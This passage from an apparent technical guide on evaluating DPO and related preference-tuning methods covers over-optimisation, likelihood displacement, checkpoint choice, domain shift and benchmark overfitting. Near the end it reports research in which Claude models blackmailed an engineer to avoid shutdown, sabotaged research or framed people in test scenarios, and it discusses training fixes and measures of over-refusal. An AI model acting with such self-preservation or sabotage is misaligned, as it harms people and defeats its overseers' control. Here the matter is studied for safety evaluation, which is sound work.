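They trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts. For each combination of method and size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, for 63 settings in all. A low $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the reference model, so the seven values produced a wide range of KL divergences. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset at four points during one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and again at the end.

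For all three methods, the win rate of the summaries rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a low $\beta$, most runs of the largest model were at their best after only a quarter of an epoch, then deteriorated as the KL divergence continued to grow. The decline began before the model had seen most of the pairs even once, so memorising them through repetition can't explain it.

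The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and hardly declined at all when trained with IPO. IPO generally kept drift smaller, which is consistent with its penalty on overly wide margins. But limiting the margin isn't always enough, because SLiC's loss doesn't reward margins beyond 1 and SLiC still performed about as badly as DPO.

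This is over-optimisation, and the idea of measuring it against KL divergence comes from earlier work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, and then trained language models against less accurate proxies for it. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They found that a simple formula described the gold score under reinforcement learning:

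$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. (The usual symbols are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) Near the start, the first term dominates and the score rises with distance. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

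$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

The score returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times its value there. Beyond that point, the formula implies that the model is worse than it was before preference tuning.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their runs, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the hump more strongly than this particular equation. A developer also can't use the formula to find the peak in advance, because its constants are fitted to finished runs.

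The team also checked whether the ordinary training figures could have been used to detect the decline. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relation disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative.

The experiment used fairly small base models because the team couldn't afford to test larger ones. Additional runs with Gemma 2 2B and with a dataset of conversations showed similar trends. GPT-4 was the only judge, and since model judges tend to favour longer answers, the true decline may have been steeper than measured.

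### What the loss leaves open

In RLHF, over-optimisation happens because the language model finds answers that the reward model overrates. DPO suffers from the same problem, which is puzzling at first because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

A toy example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how two models can have the same loss but behave completely differently. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model assigns A and B equal probability. The data contains two contradictory pairs, because one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. The loss is lowest when the tuned model also assigns A and B equal probability. A model that writes each of them half the time satisfies this, but so does a model that almost always writes C, an answer nobody has judged.

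Real datasets leave far more room for this because they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The team confirmed the effect in a small network, using an artificial task with one preference pair. With all three methods, the network gave a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the data.

The formula for RLHF includes a KL penalty that should prevent this, and DPO's derivation starts from that formula. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the protection weakens. When the reward margin $m$ is small, DPO's loss is approximately

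$$0.69 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

The middle term rewards the model for widening the margin. The last term, which is squared, counteracts this, and has the same effect on the model as a KL penalty as long as the answers in the pairs are typical of what the model currently writes. They may well be at the start of training, if the reference model wrote them. But the pairs stay fixed as the model changes, and once it no longer writes similar answers, the squared term restrains it only on the old ones and tends to push probability towards answers that appear in no pair.

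RLHF doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the penalty on answers the model has just written. In a small example with four possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction in which DPO's squared term pushes the model with the direction of a true KL penalty. The two were closely aligned when $\beta$ was high but could be opposite when it was very low. This suggests that lowering $\beta$ to get a bigger effect weakens the protection more than the formula implies.

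Developers should measure drift on new answers, because the implicit rewards in a training log are computed from the stored pairs and don't measure how far the model's own writing has moved. To estimate the KL divergence, they have the tuned model answer some held-out prompts, then compare the probabilities that it and the reference model assign to those answers. This needs no judge and takes little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training).

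### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Both answers in pair B lose probability. This is an example of what *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely on average even though the loss falls. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as a paraphrase of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers.

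They showed both kinds in the simplest possible setting. A model reads a statement and says whether it agrees, using a single token, and DPO trains it on just one prompt. These are some of the largest drops in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | "yes" |
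| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "no", but also "yes" |

In the first row, the model only switched to a different spelling of the same answer. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

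The cause lies in how the model represents words. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and tokens with related meanings tend to have related vectors. When the model trains on one pair of single tokens, the log-probability of any other token changes in line with

$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

apart from a shift that is the same for all of these tokens. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they have in common, including the sense of refusal. What remains may have little to do with the meaning of "No", and the tokens that happen to point in that direction gain the most. "Yes" can be one of them.

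For longer answers, the theory gives a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Let $u$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer and $v$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is $u \cdot v - u \cdot u$, and a higher value predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The amount of wording that differed between the two answers didn't predict the effect.

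The most worrying result came from an attempt to make two models that were already moderately safe, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. But the models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

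The DPO training was meant only to make the models refuse, and the loss fell as it should, but both models refused less often afterwards. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

The team's remedy was to remove pairs with similar answers. Refusal rates rose when it kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely, also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. DPO worked normally on a separate, human-labelled set of more varied answers.

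It would be wrong to conclude that a falling probability is always a bad sign. Developers often apply SFT to the chosen answers first, so the reference model already writes answers of that kind. In that case the average implicit reward of the chosen answers, divided by $\beta$, is roughly

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

which is zero at the start and has to become negative as soon as the model changes. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this quantity, they got another hump. Summaries improved while the chosen answers were becoming less likely, and got worse only after the fall had gone further.

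A study of software agents reached a stricter conclusion. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to handle customer service tasks by calling the right tools. The 161 preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. Where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, the successful action became the chosen answer. Tang tried 16 DPO settings and describes three of them in detail:

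| Result on the tasks | Average implicit reward of chosen answers | Reward margin | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfitted, with banking tasks collapsing | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Severe loss of existing skills | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The worst of the three had the largest margin and the highest accuracy. Across all 16 settings, a positive implicit reward for the chosen answers was a better sign of success than either margin or accuracy.

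The difference from the summarising experiment may come from the task. A post has many good summaries, so when one becomes less likely, another can easily become more likely. A tool call is usually right or wrong, and the chosen actions here were ones the model had already got right by itself, so making them less likely probably makes mistakes more likely. However, Tang used a single model, trained and tested it on the same set of tasks, and picked the best setting by its final score. The rule is a sensible warning sign for tasks with few correct answers, but not a general law.

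### Memorising, padding and over-optimisation

Training can go wrong in several ways that look alike if one watches only the training loss.

A model that memorises its training pairs fits the noise in them, including labels that the same person might reverse a few days later. Its loss keeps falling on the training pairs but starts to rise on held-out ones. The Pythia model that corrected so few rankings eventually showed this pattern when the researchers continued training for five epochs. Held-out pairs are the right way to detect memorisation, and training for fewer epochs often reduces it.

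Held-out pairs are much less useful when the model exploits a shallow feature, such as length. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 65% of all pairs. A model that has learned only to favour longer answers will have a reward accuracy of about 65% on both the training pairs and held-out pairs from the same source. The developer can check for this by calculating accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter. If accuracy is low on these pairs and high on the rest, the model has mostly learned to favour longer answers.

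Park and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Rafailov and colleagues, found that answers from DPO models grew longer throughout training, even after the win rate had stopped improving. Rafailov's team had each model answer held-out prompts and calculated how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted the reward far better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better when a high $\beta$ kept the model close to the reference. The team suggests that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, learns the simplest feature of the data first.

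A length penalty did not cure over-optimisation when the team tried one on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Length-adjusted win rates improved, but the hump remained and may have become more pronounced. When the model stayed close to the reference, the penalty lowered the ordinary win rate. Length is therefore only one of the things that DPO can exploit.

Over-optimisation is the broader term, since it describes an outcome and not a cause. Memorising and padding can both contribute to it, and so can likelihood displacement. These are the signs that help to tell the problems apart:

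| Problem | Loss on held-out pairs | The model's new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising the pairs | Rises while the training loss falls | May stay good for a while |
| Exploiting length | Can keep falling | Grow longer, with no gain in win rate at equal length |
| Over-optimisation in general | May fall or rise | Win rate stalls or falls as KL divergence grows |

Comparing the loss between two datasets is also misleading, because the loss depends on how easy the data is to fit as well as on the model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, trained models on separate halves of a dataset. One half contained the prompts whose possible answers differed most clearly according to a reward model, and the loss on it fell faster and further. The model trained on that half also had a slightly better win rate (40.9% against 38.6% in one comparison),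 but its loss would probably have been lower in any case because clear-cut pairs are easier to fit.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run typically produces several checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one as the final model. For DPO, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data is often the wrong choice, although picking it, known as early stopping, is the standard approach in machine learning.

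Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested models of 7 to 34 billion parameters in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained each model on UltraFeedback for several epochs and used AlpacaEval to compare it with the model before DPO. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses generally went with higher win rates. They propose a replacement for DPO, so they had a reason to look for DPO's weaknesses, but the finding agrees with the earlier experiments.

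Their alternative trains several small add-ons to the same model, each on a different part of the data. When writing an answer, the model uses the add-on that gives that answer the lowest probability, so an answer is likely only if every add-on gives it a high probability. With a suitable number of add-ons, the win rate rose and then levelled off without later dropping.

Not every DPO run gets worse, however. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of UltraFeedback for two epochs and tested it every 2,000 steps. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 24.2% to a peak of 36.5% and finished at 36.4%, a drop equivalent to less than one of the test's 805 prompts. Their very low learning rate, which shrank towards the end of training, may have kept the model from drifting too far.

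| Experiment | When the win rate peaked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 6.9B model, low $\beta$ | After a quarter of an epoch | It fell |
| Barla and colleagues, 7B to 34B models | After the first few epochs | It fell significantly |
| Guo and colleagues, 8B model | After about 64% of the data | It stayed level |

No fixed stopping point would have suited all three, because their models, learning rates and training methods differ too much. A rule such as "stop after one epoch" is therefore only a starting guess.

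Zhang and Ranganath argue that the developer should pick the checkpoint by win rate. This follows from their proof, mentioned earlier, that only a win rate reflects both people's preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy don't reflect how often the model writes an answer, because they count stored answers it might never write.

DPO's loss fails for the same reason, and for another that would remain even if the pairs always contained the model's latest answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when the model's reward margin implies a 60% probability that A is preferred, but the win rate is highest when the model always writes A. The loss measures how accurately the model predicts people's choices, and more accurate predictions don't necessarily mean better answers.

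Training directly for win rate does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and Ranganath tried 72 variants of such training, including standard RLHF, on a small model. RLHF did much worse than the theory predicted, with win rates on one dataset ranging from 55% to 70% depending on $\beta$, and some of the other variants lost to the model they had started from. The difficulty was optimisation, which is less stable for these methods than for DPO. Training loss did correlate with win rate across the variants, however, so the warning about loss applies most to DPO and similar methods, whose loss measures something other than win rate.

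Their argument that win rate is the only sound measure is also limited to cases where preferences are the only information available. A developer usually knows other things that matter, such as whether an answer is true, and can test for those separately. Win rate reflects the faults of its judge too, so the checkpoint that a model judge rates highest may just be the one with the longest answers.

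Picking the best of several checkpoints inflates its score, just as picking the best of several tuned versions does in a spot check. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five will be about four points too high on average, by luck. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts makes the errors more alike, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Neighbouring checkpoints are often too similar to separate with 200 prompts, and then it is reasonable to take the earlier one, which has usually drifted less. The chosen checkpoint needs a second test on new prompts.

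## New prompts, new domains and unseen tests

The prompts for that second test often come from the same source as the training pairs. A developer who tuned a model to summarize Reddit posts might set aside 500 other Reddit posts and test on those. But users may also want summaries of news articles, contracts or emails, so the developer needs to test on those too.

### The generalisation gap

Researchers usually summarise such a test with the generalisation gap:

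$$\text{gap} = S_{\text{source}} - S_{\text{target}}$$

$S_{\text{source}}$ is the model's score on prompts like those in its training data, and $S_{\text{target}}$ is its score on prompts from another domain. The DPO model of Rafailov and colleagues won 61% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36% on news articles, a gap of 25 points.

A model can have a small gap between its source and target scores because both are poor, and a model that ignored its prompts could have a gap of zero. Suppose model A scores 40% on the source domain and 38% on the target, while model B scores 85% and 60%. A's gap is 2 points and B's is 25, but B is better in both domains.

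A large gap can also come from the test. The target prompts may be harder, or the baseline's answers to them may be better. Suppose a model scores 50% on the source and 25% on the target before tuning, and 70% and 45% afterwards. The gap is 25 points both times, even though the whole gain carried over. It therefore helps to measure the gap before tuning as well:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{after}} - \text{gap}_{\text{before}} = \text{gain}_{\text{source}} - \text{gain}_{\text{target}}$$

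The gap widens whenever the source gain exceeds the target gain, even if the target gain is large. The two gains are therefore more useful than the gap for judging whether an improvement transfers.

### Five preference methods on a second domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured the gap for SFT and five preference-tuning methods: DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer rather than preference pairs. ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss without a reference model. GRPO uses a reward model, as PPO does, but scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

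They started from two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and tested three changes of domain: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from questions about engineering to questions about cooking, and from harmful requests about cybercrime to ones about violence. For the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a human-written one. These are Llama's win rates on summaries when all of its training data came from Reddit:

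| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap | Change on news since SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | +22.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | +15.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | −0.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | +23.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | +22.7 |

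DPO and GRPO did equally well on news, and DPO scored 27 points higher on Reddit, the source domain. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO over-specialises in its source domain and that GRPO avoids this, because GRPO's gap between the two domains is about an eighth the size of DPO's. GRPO's gap is smaller only because it scored lower on Reddit. PPO has the smallest gap of all because it made the model worse at the task in its training data, so a developer who chose by gap alone would pick PPO.

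The charge of over-specialisation is still partly right. DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so about a quarter of the gain did not carry over. But the untuned model already had a 29-point gap between the two, so most of DPO's 32-point gap is probably because the news test is harder.

Untuned OLMo had a small gap between two poor scores, winning 41.8% of comparisons on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After SFT on news and DPO on Reddit, it won 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news. The gap grew from under 3 points to over 30, although the model did much better in both domains.

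On the engineering and cooking questions, the gaps were close to zero for nearly every method, which the paper takes as a sign that helpfulness transfers easily. But Llama won 61.4% of comparisons on cooking questions before any tuning and 61.5% after SFT and DPO on engineering questions, so the small gap on cooking doesn't show that an improvement transferred.

A new domain can need new judging criteria as well as new prompts. Asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model tuned on engineering answered in terms of fat, smoke and fire, and the ordinary judge missed that this was the wrong style for a cooking question. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the subject, that model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

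In the safety tests, an automatic filter accepted 38% of untuned Llama's answers about cybercrime and 33% of its answers about violence. After SFT on cybercrime examples, the filter accepted roughly 40% of the answers about violence, so learning to handle requests about cybercrime helped little with requests about violence. Each experiment covers only one direction, and the researchers did not check whether training on violence would have helped with cybercrime.

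### Synthetic data and the loss of variety

One remedy is to train on the target domain, but developers often have prompts from that domain without preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues therefore had a larger "teacher" model answer the target prompts. They marked the teacher's answer as chosen and the original human answer as rejected, without asking anyone which was better. For SFT, they used only the teacher's answers.

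To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the domain, they also made synthetic data from Reddit posts. These are Llama's win rates on summaries:

| Training data | SFT, Reddit | SFT, news | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Synthetic Reddit data | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Synthetic news data | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

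On news, replacing the original data with the teacher's Reddit summaries added 8 points for SFT and 5 for DPO. Having the teacher summarize news articles instead added another 39 points for SFT and 16 for DPO. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from matching the target domain. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as all of it, so the method doesn't require generating much data.

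Synthetic news data also gave better results than synthetic Reddit data on Reddit itself, by 23 points for SFT, which makes domain matching a doubtful, or at least incomplete, explanation. Perhaps the teacher's news summaries were longer or more polished, and the judge rewarded those qualities in both domains. It is hard to tell, because the win rates aren't corrected for length. News is also no longer a new domain for a model trained on news prompts, so its score there isn't evidence of generalisation, though it may be a fair guide to how well the model will serve news readers.

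The synthetic data also made the model's writing much more uniform. To measure this, the team had each model write 16 summaries of the same text, for 500 texts. A separate network turned each summary into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and the diversity score is one minus the average similarity of the 120 possible pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Sixteen identical summaries would score zero. These are some of Llama's scores:

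| Training | Diversity |
|---|---|
| SFT on original Reddit data | 0.46 |
| SFT on original data from both domains | 0.31 |
| SFT and DPO on original Reddit data | 0.24 |
| Offline methods such as DPO, on synthetic news data | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| PPO and GRPO, on synthetic news data | 0.22 and 0.25 |

Ordinary preference tuning already reduces variety somewhat, since the model learns to favour the kinds of answer that people chose. Synthetic data reduces it further because a single teacher model wrote all the chosen answers. Human summaries come from many people with different habits, so a model that imitates them has to spread its probability over many styles. With one teacher, it can concentrate on that teacher's phrases. In DPO, each pair also matches the teacher's answer with a human's, so the model can reliably lower the loss by copying any habit peculiar to the teacher. PPO and GRPO kept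 more variety, probably because they train on the model's own changing answers and limit its drift on those.

The tuned model's summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. About 10% of its summaries had this pattern, close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%, compared with 0.2% of the human ones.

A win rate can't detect this lack of diversity, because the judge reads one summary at a time and each is fluent. Users who read many of them would notice. How much it matters depends on the task. Consistent summaries of a news story may be welcome, but 16 nearly identical ideas for a short story are not. SFT on original data from both domains was a reasonable compromise, with a win rate of 57% on news and four times the diversity.

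### Five qualities in place of one win rate

A change of domain can improve one quality of a model's answers and worsen another, and an overall win rate doesn't separate the two effects. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored five qualities separately: factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity", which means offering a legitimate alternative when refusing a harmful request. They applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, after SFT.

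For most of these qualities, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Three experts checked its verdicts on 1,920 answers. They agreed with 98.4% of its verdicts on safety, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness.

The last figure is poor for a choice between only two verdicts. The first is less impressive than it looks, because the team did not use kappa to correct for chance agreement. The answers in this check came from four more capable models, one of them the judge itself, and may seldom have been unsafe. If so, chance agreement would be very high.

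The change of test mattered most for harmful requests. These are the shares of such requests that each model wrongly answered, first on held-out requests from the source of the safety training data and then on two other collections:

| Method | Same source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
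| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The SFT model is not a fair comparison because its training included no safety data. The other four were trained on the same safety data, and on familiar requests they were within 7 points of one another. On DataAdvisor, two failed about one time in 50 and the other two failed at least a third of the time. A developer who tested only on the original source would have concluded that all four were fairly safe.

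It is too early to conclude that DPO is the safest method, because each method had its own settings and Karouzos and colleagues got the opposite order on OLMo. When they skipped SFT and trained on the cybercrime data alone, KTO scored 76.5% on requests about violence and DPO scored 58.1%. The ranking seems to depend on the model and data, so neither study can replace a test of the developer's own model.

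Other qualities changed in different directions depending on the test. Every method had a factuality gap of 10 to 19 points on AlpacaEval, but the gaps ranged from −9 to +2 on a set of multi-step instructions. DPO's answers scored 18 points lower for conciseness on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts, but 10 points higher on summaries of Reddit posts, which were a new task for this model. Many different tests fall outside the training distribution, and a result on one can't be assumed to hold for the rest.

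In the proactivity results, every method did much worse on new requests than on familiar ones (DPO by 31 points on BeaverTails, SFT by 44), but some of the drop may come from the reference answers rather than from poor generalisation. The references for familiar requests came from the original dataset, while Llama-3.1-70B wrote the new ones and people corrected them. The new references were probably stronger, and Llama-3.1-70B was also the judge, so it was comparing the models' answers with its own writing.

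### Ranking unfamiliar answers

The previous tests examine what a tuned model writes. Another way to study transfer is to test whether the model can still tell good answers from bad ones when the pairs come from outside its training dataset. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained each of three models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one preference dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

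On the familiar dataset, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in over 90% of them. DPO's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The difference also appeared when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news, or only the answers, by having a different model write them.

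The reason isn't certain, but DPO has the harder task. A separate reward model only has to learn to score an answer, while DPO has to change how likely the language model is to write it. What DPO learns may depend more on the wording of the training answers.

A model that ranks unfamiliar answers slightly worse may still write good ones, so a 3-point drop in accuracy shouldn't worry someone who only wants to use a DPO model. The drop matters more when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new pairs for another round of training. When Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B, the first round of DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when they labelled the pairs with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% when they used the implicit reward.

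### Development suites and unseen suites

A benchmark, like a favourite test prompt, is no longer held-out data once a team has used it to choose between dozens of data mixes and settings.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) guarded against this when building the open family of models described in *Tülu 3*. They used two sets of benchmarks covering the same skills: a development suite for making decisions, and an unseen suite whose scores they did not look at while building the models. For mathematics, the development suite included MATH and the unseen suite included DeepMind Mathematics. They designed the unseen tests independently, with plain instructions like those a user might write instead of a series of worked examples.

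These are some of the scores before and after DPO, for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 70B SFT | 70B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (development) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| IFEval (development) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (unseen) | 17.6 | 23.9 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Average, development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
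| Average, unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 44.4 |

On average, DPO improved scores on both suites, so most of the team's decisions seem to have been sound. The exception was mathematics, where DPO added about 10 points on MATH at each model size but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. The two benchmarks also followed different trends when the team increased the number of preference pairs.

The missing gain was mostly explained by format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use, and the models had learned to write LaTeX everywhere. On DeepMind Mathematics this often disrupted their working. It also interfered with the program that extracts the final answer, so some of the missing gain may be a scoring fault. But the models did overuse LaTeX, and the team would probably have missed this if it had tested them only on MATH.

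IFEval-OOD tests 52 kinds of precise instruction that are not among the 25 in IFEval. Every model did far worse on it than on IFEval, with gaps of over 50 points, and Lambert and colleagues suggest that models generally overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since some of the new instructions are very hard, such as beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

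Better evidence comes from removing training data. The SFT mix contained synthetic examples aimed at particular skills, including following precise instructions. Without them, the 8B model's score fell from 72.8 to 53.6 on IFEval, the development test, but went from 17.6 to 18.0 on IFEval-OOD, the unseen test. The examples had therefore improved performance only on the development test. Here too, the gains are more informative than the gap between the two scores.

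An unseen suite works only once, because it becomes a development suite when a team changes the model after seeing the scores. Small tests are also noisy. The 8B model's score on the unseen coding test fell from 11.5 to 9.5 after DPO, which is equivalent to three of the test's 148 problems. The Tülu 3 team had no unseen test for safety, where overfitting may do the most harm.

### Training on the test, or on the reasons

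Anthropic ran into that problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed a person for a crime when a scenario gave it the chance.

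Their first attempt used about 10,000 invented scenarios that were much like the traps, but with the AI always behaving well. They then added instructions that led the AI to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The third approach instead used ordinary chats in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the traps |
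|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the traps but differed in a separate automated audit of a much wider range of misbehaviour. In that audit, training on trap-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the trap-like scenarios, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

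Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on a test can do more harm than good, because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. They still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

They think the advice data succeeded because it teaches why an action is right as well as which action to take. The third row of the table supports this, since adding reasons to similar scenarios cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. But reasons can't be the full explanation, because the larger set of trap-like scenarios also included them and still did worse in the audit. The advice data also had more careful answers. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Variety, quality and reasons all seem to have contributed, but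 the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

These experiments mostly used SFT rather than preference pairs, on models that only Anthropic can train. But the same danger exists for preference tuning whenever a developer writes pairs to fix failures on a particular test.

The good results with advice data don't show that broad transfer is now routine. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another team at Anthropic, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Even a wide audit covers a limited set of situations. In a separate project that had AI agents fix alignment failures, Anthropic described such audits as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive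 further training on other tasks.

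## Safety tests after tuning

The choice recorded in a preference pair may have nothing to do with safety. On ordinary requests the more helpful answer usually wins, so a model tuned on such pairs may become more willing to comply with everything, including requests it should refuse. A win rate on ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the test contains no harmful requests. A safety test therefore needs prompts of its own and at least four separate rates:

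- Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.
- The false-statement rate is the share of factual questions that it answers wrongly.
- The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts containing a user's mistaken belief on which the model agrees with the user.

A model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one, but it is useless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures harmful compliance and over-refusal together. It names XSTest and OR-Bench as the usual tests of over-refusal. Both include harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

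### Refusals before and after preference tuning

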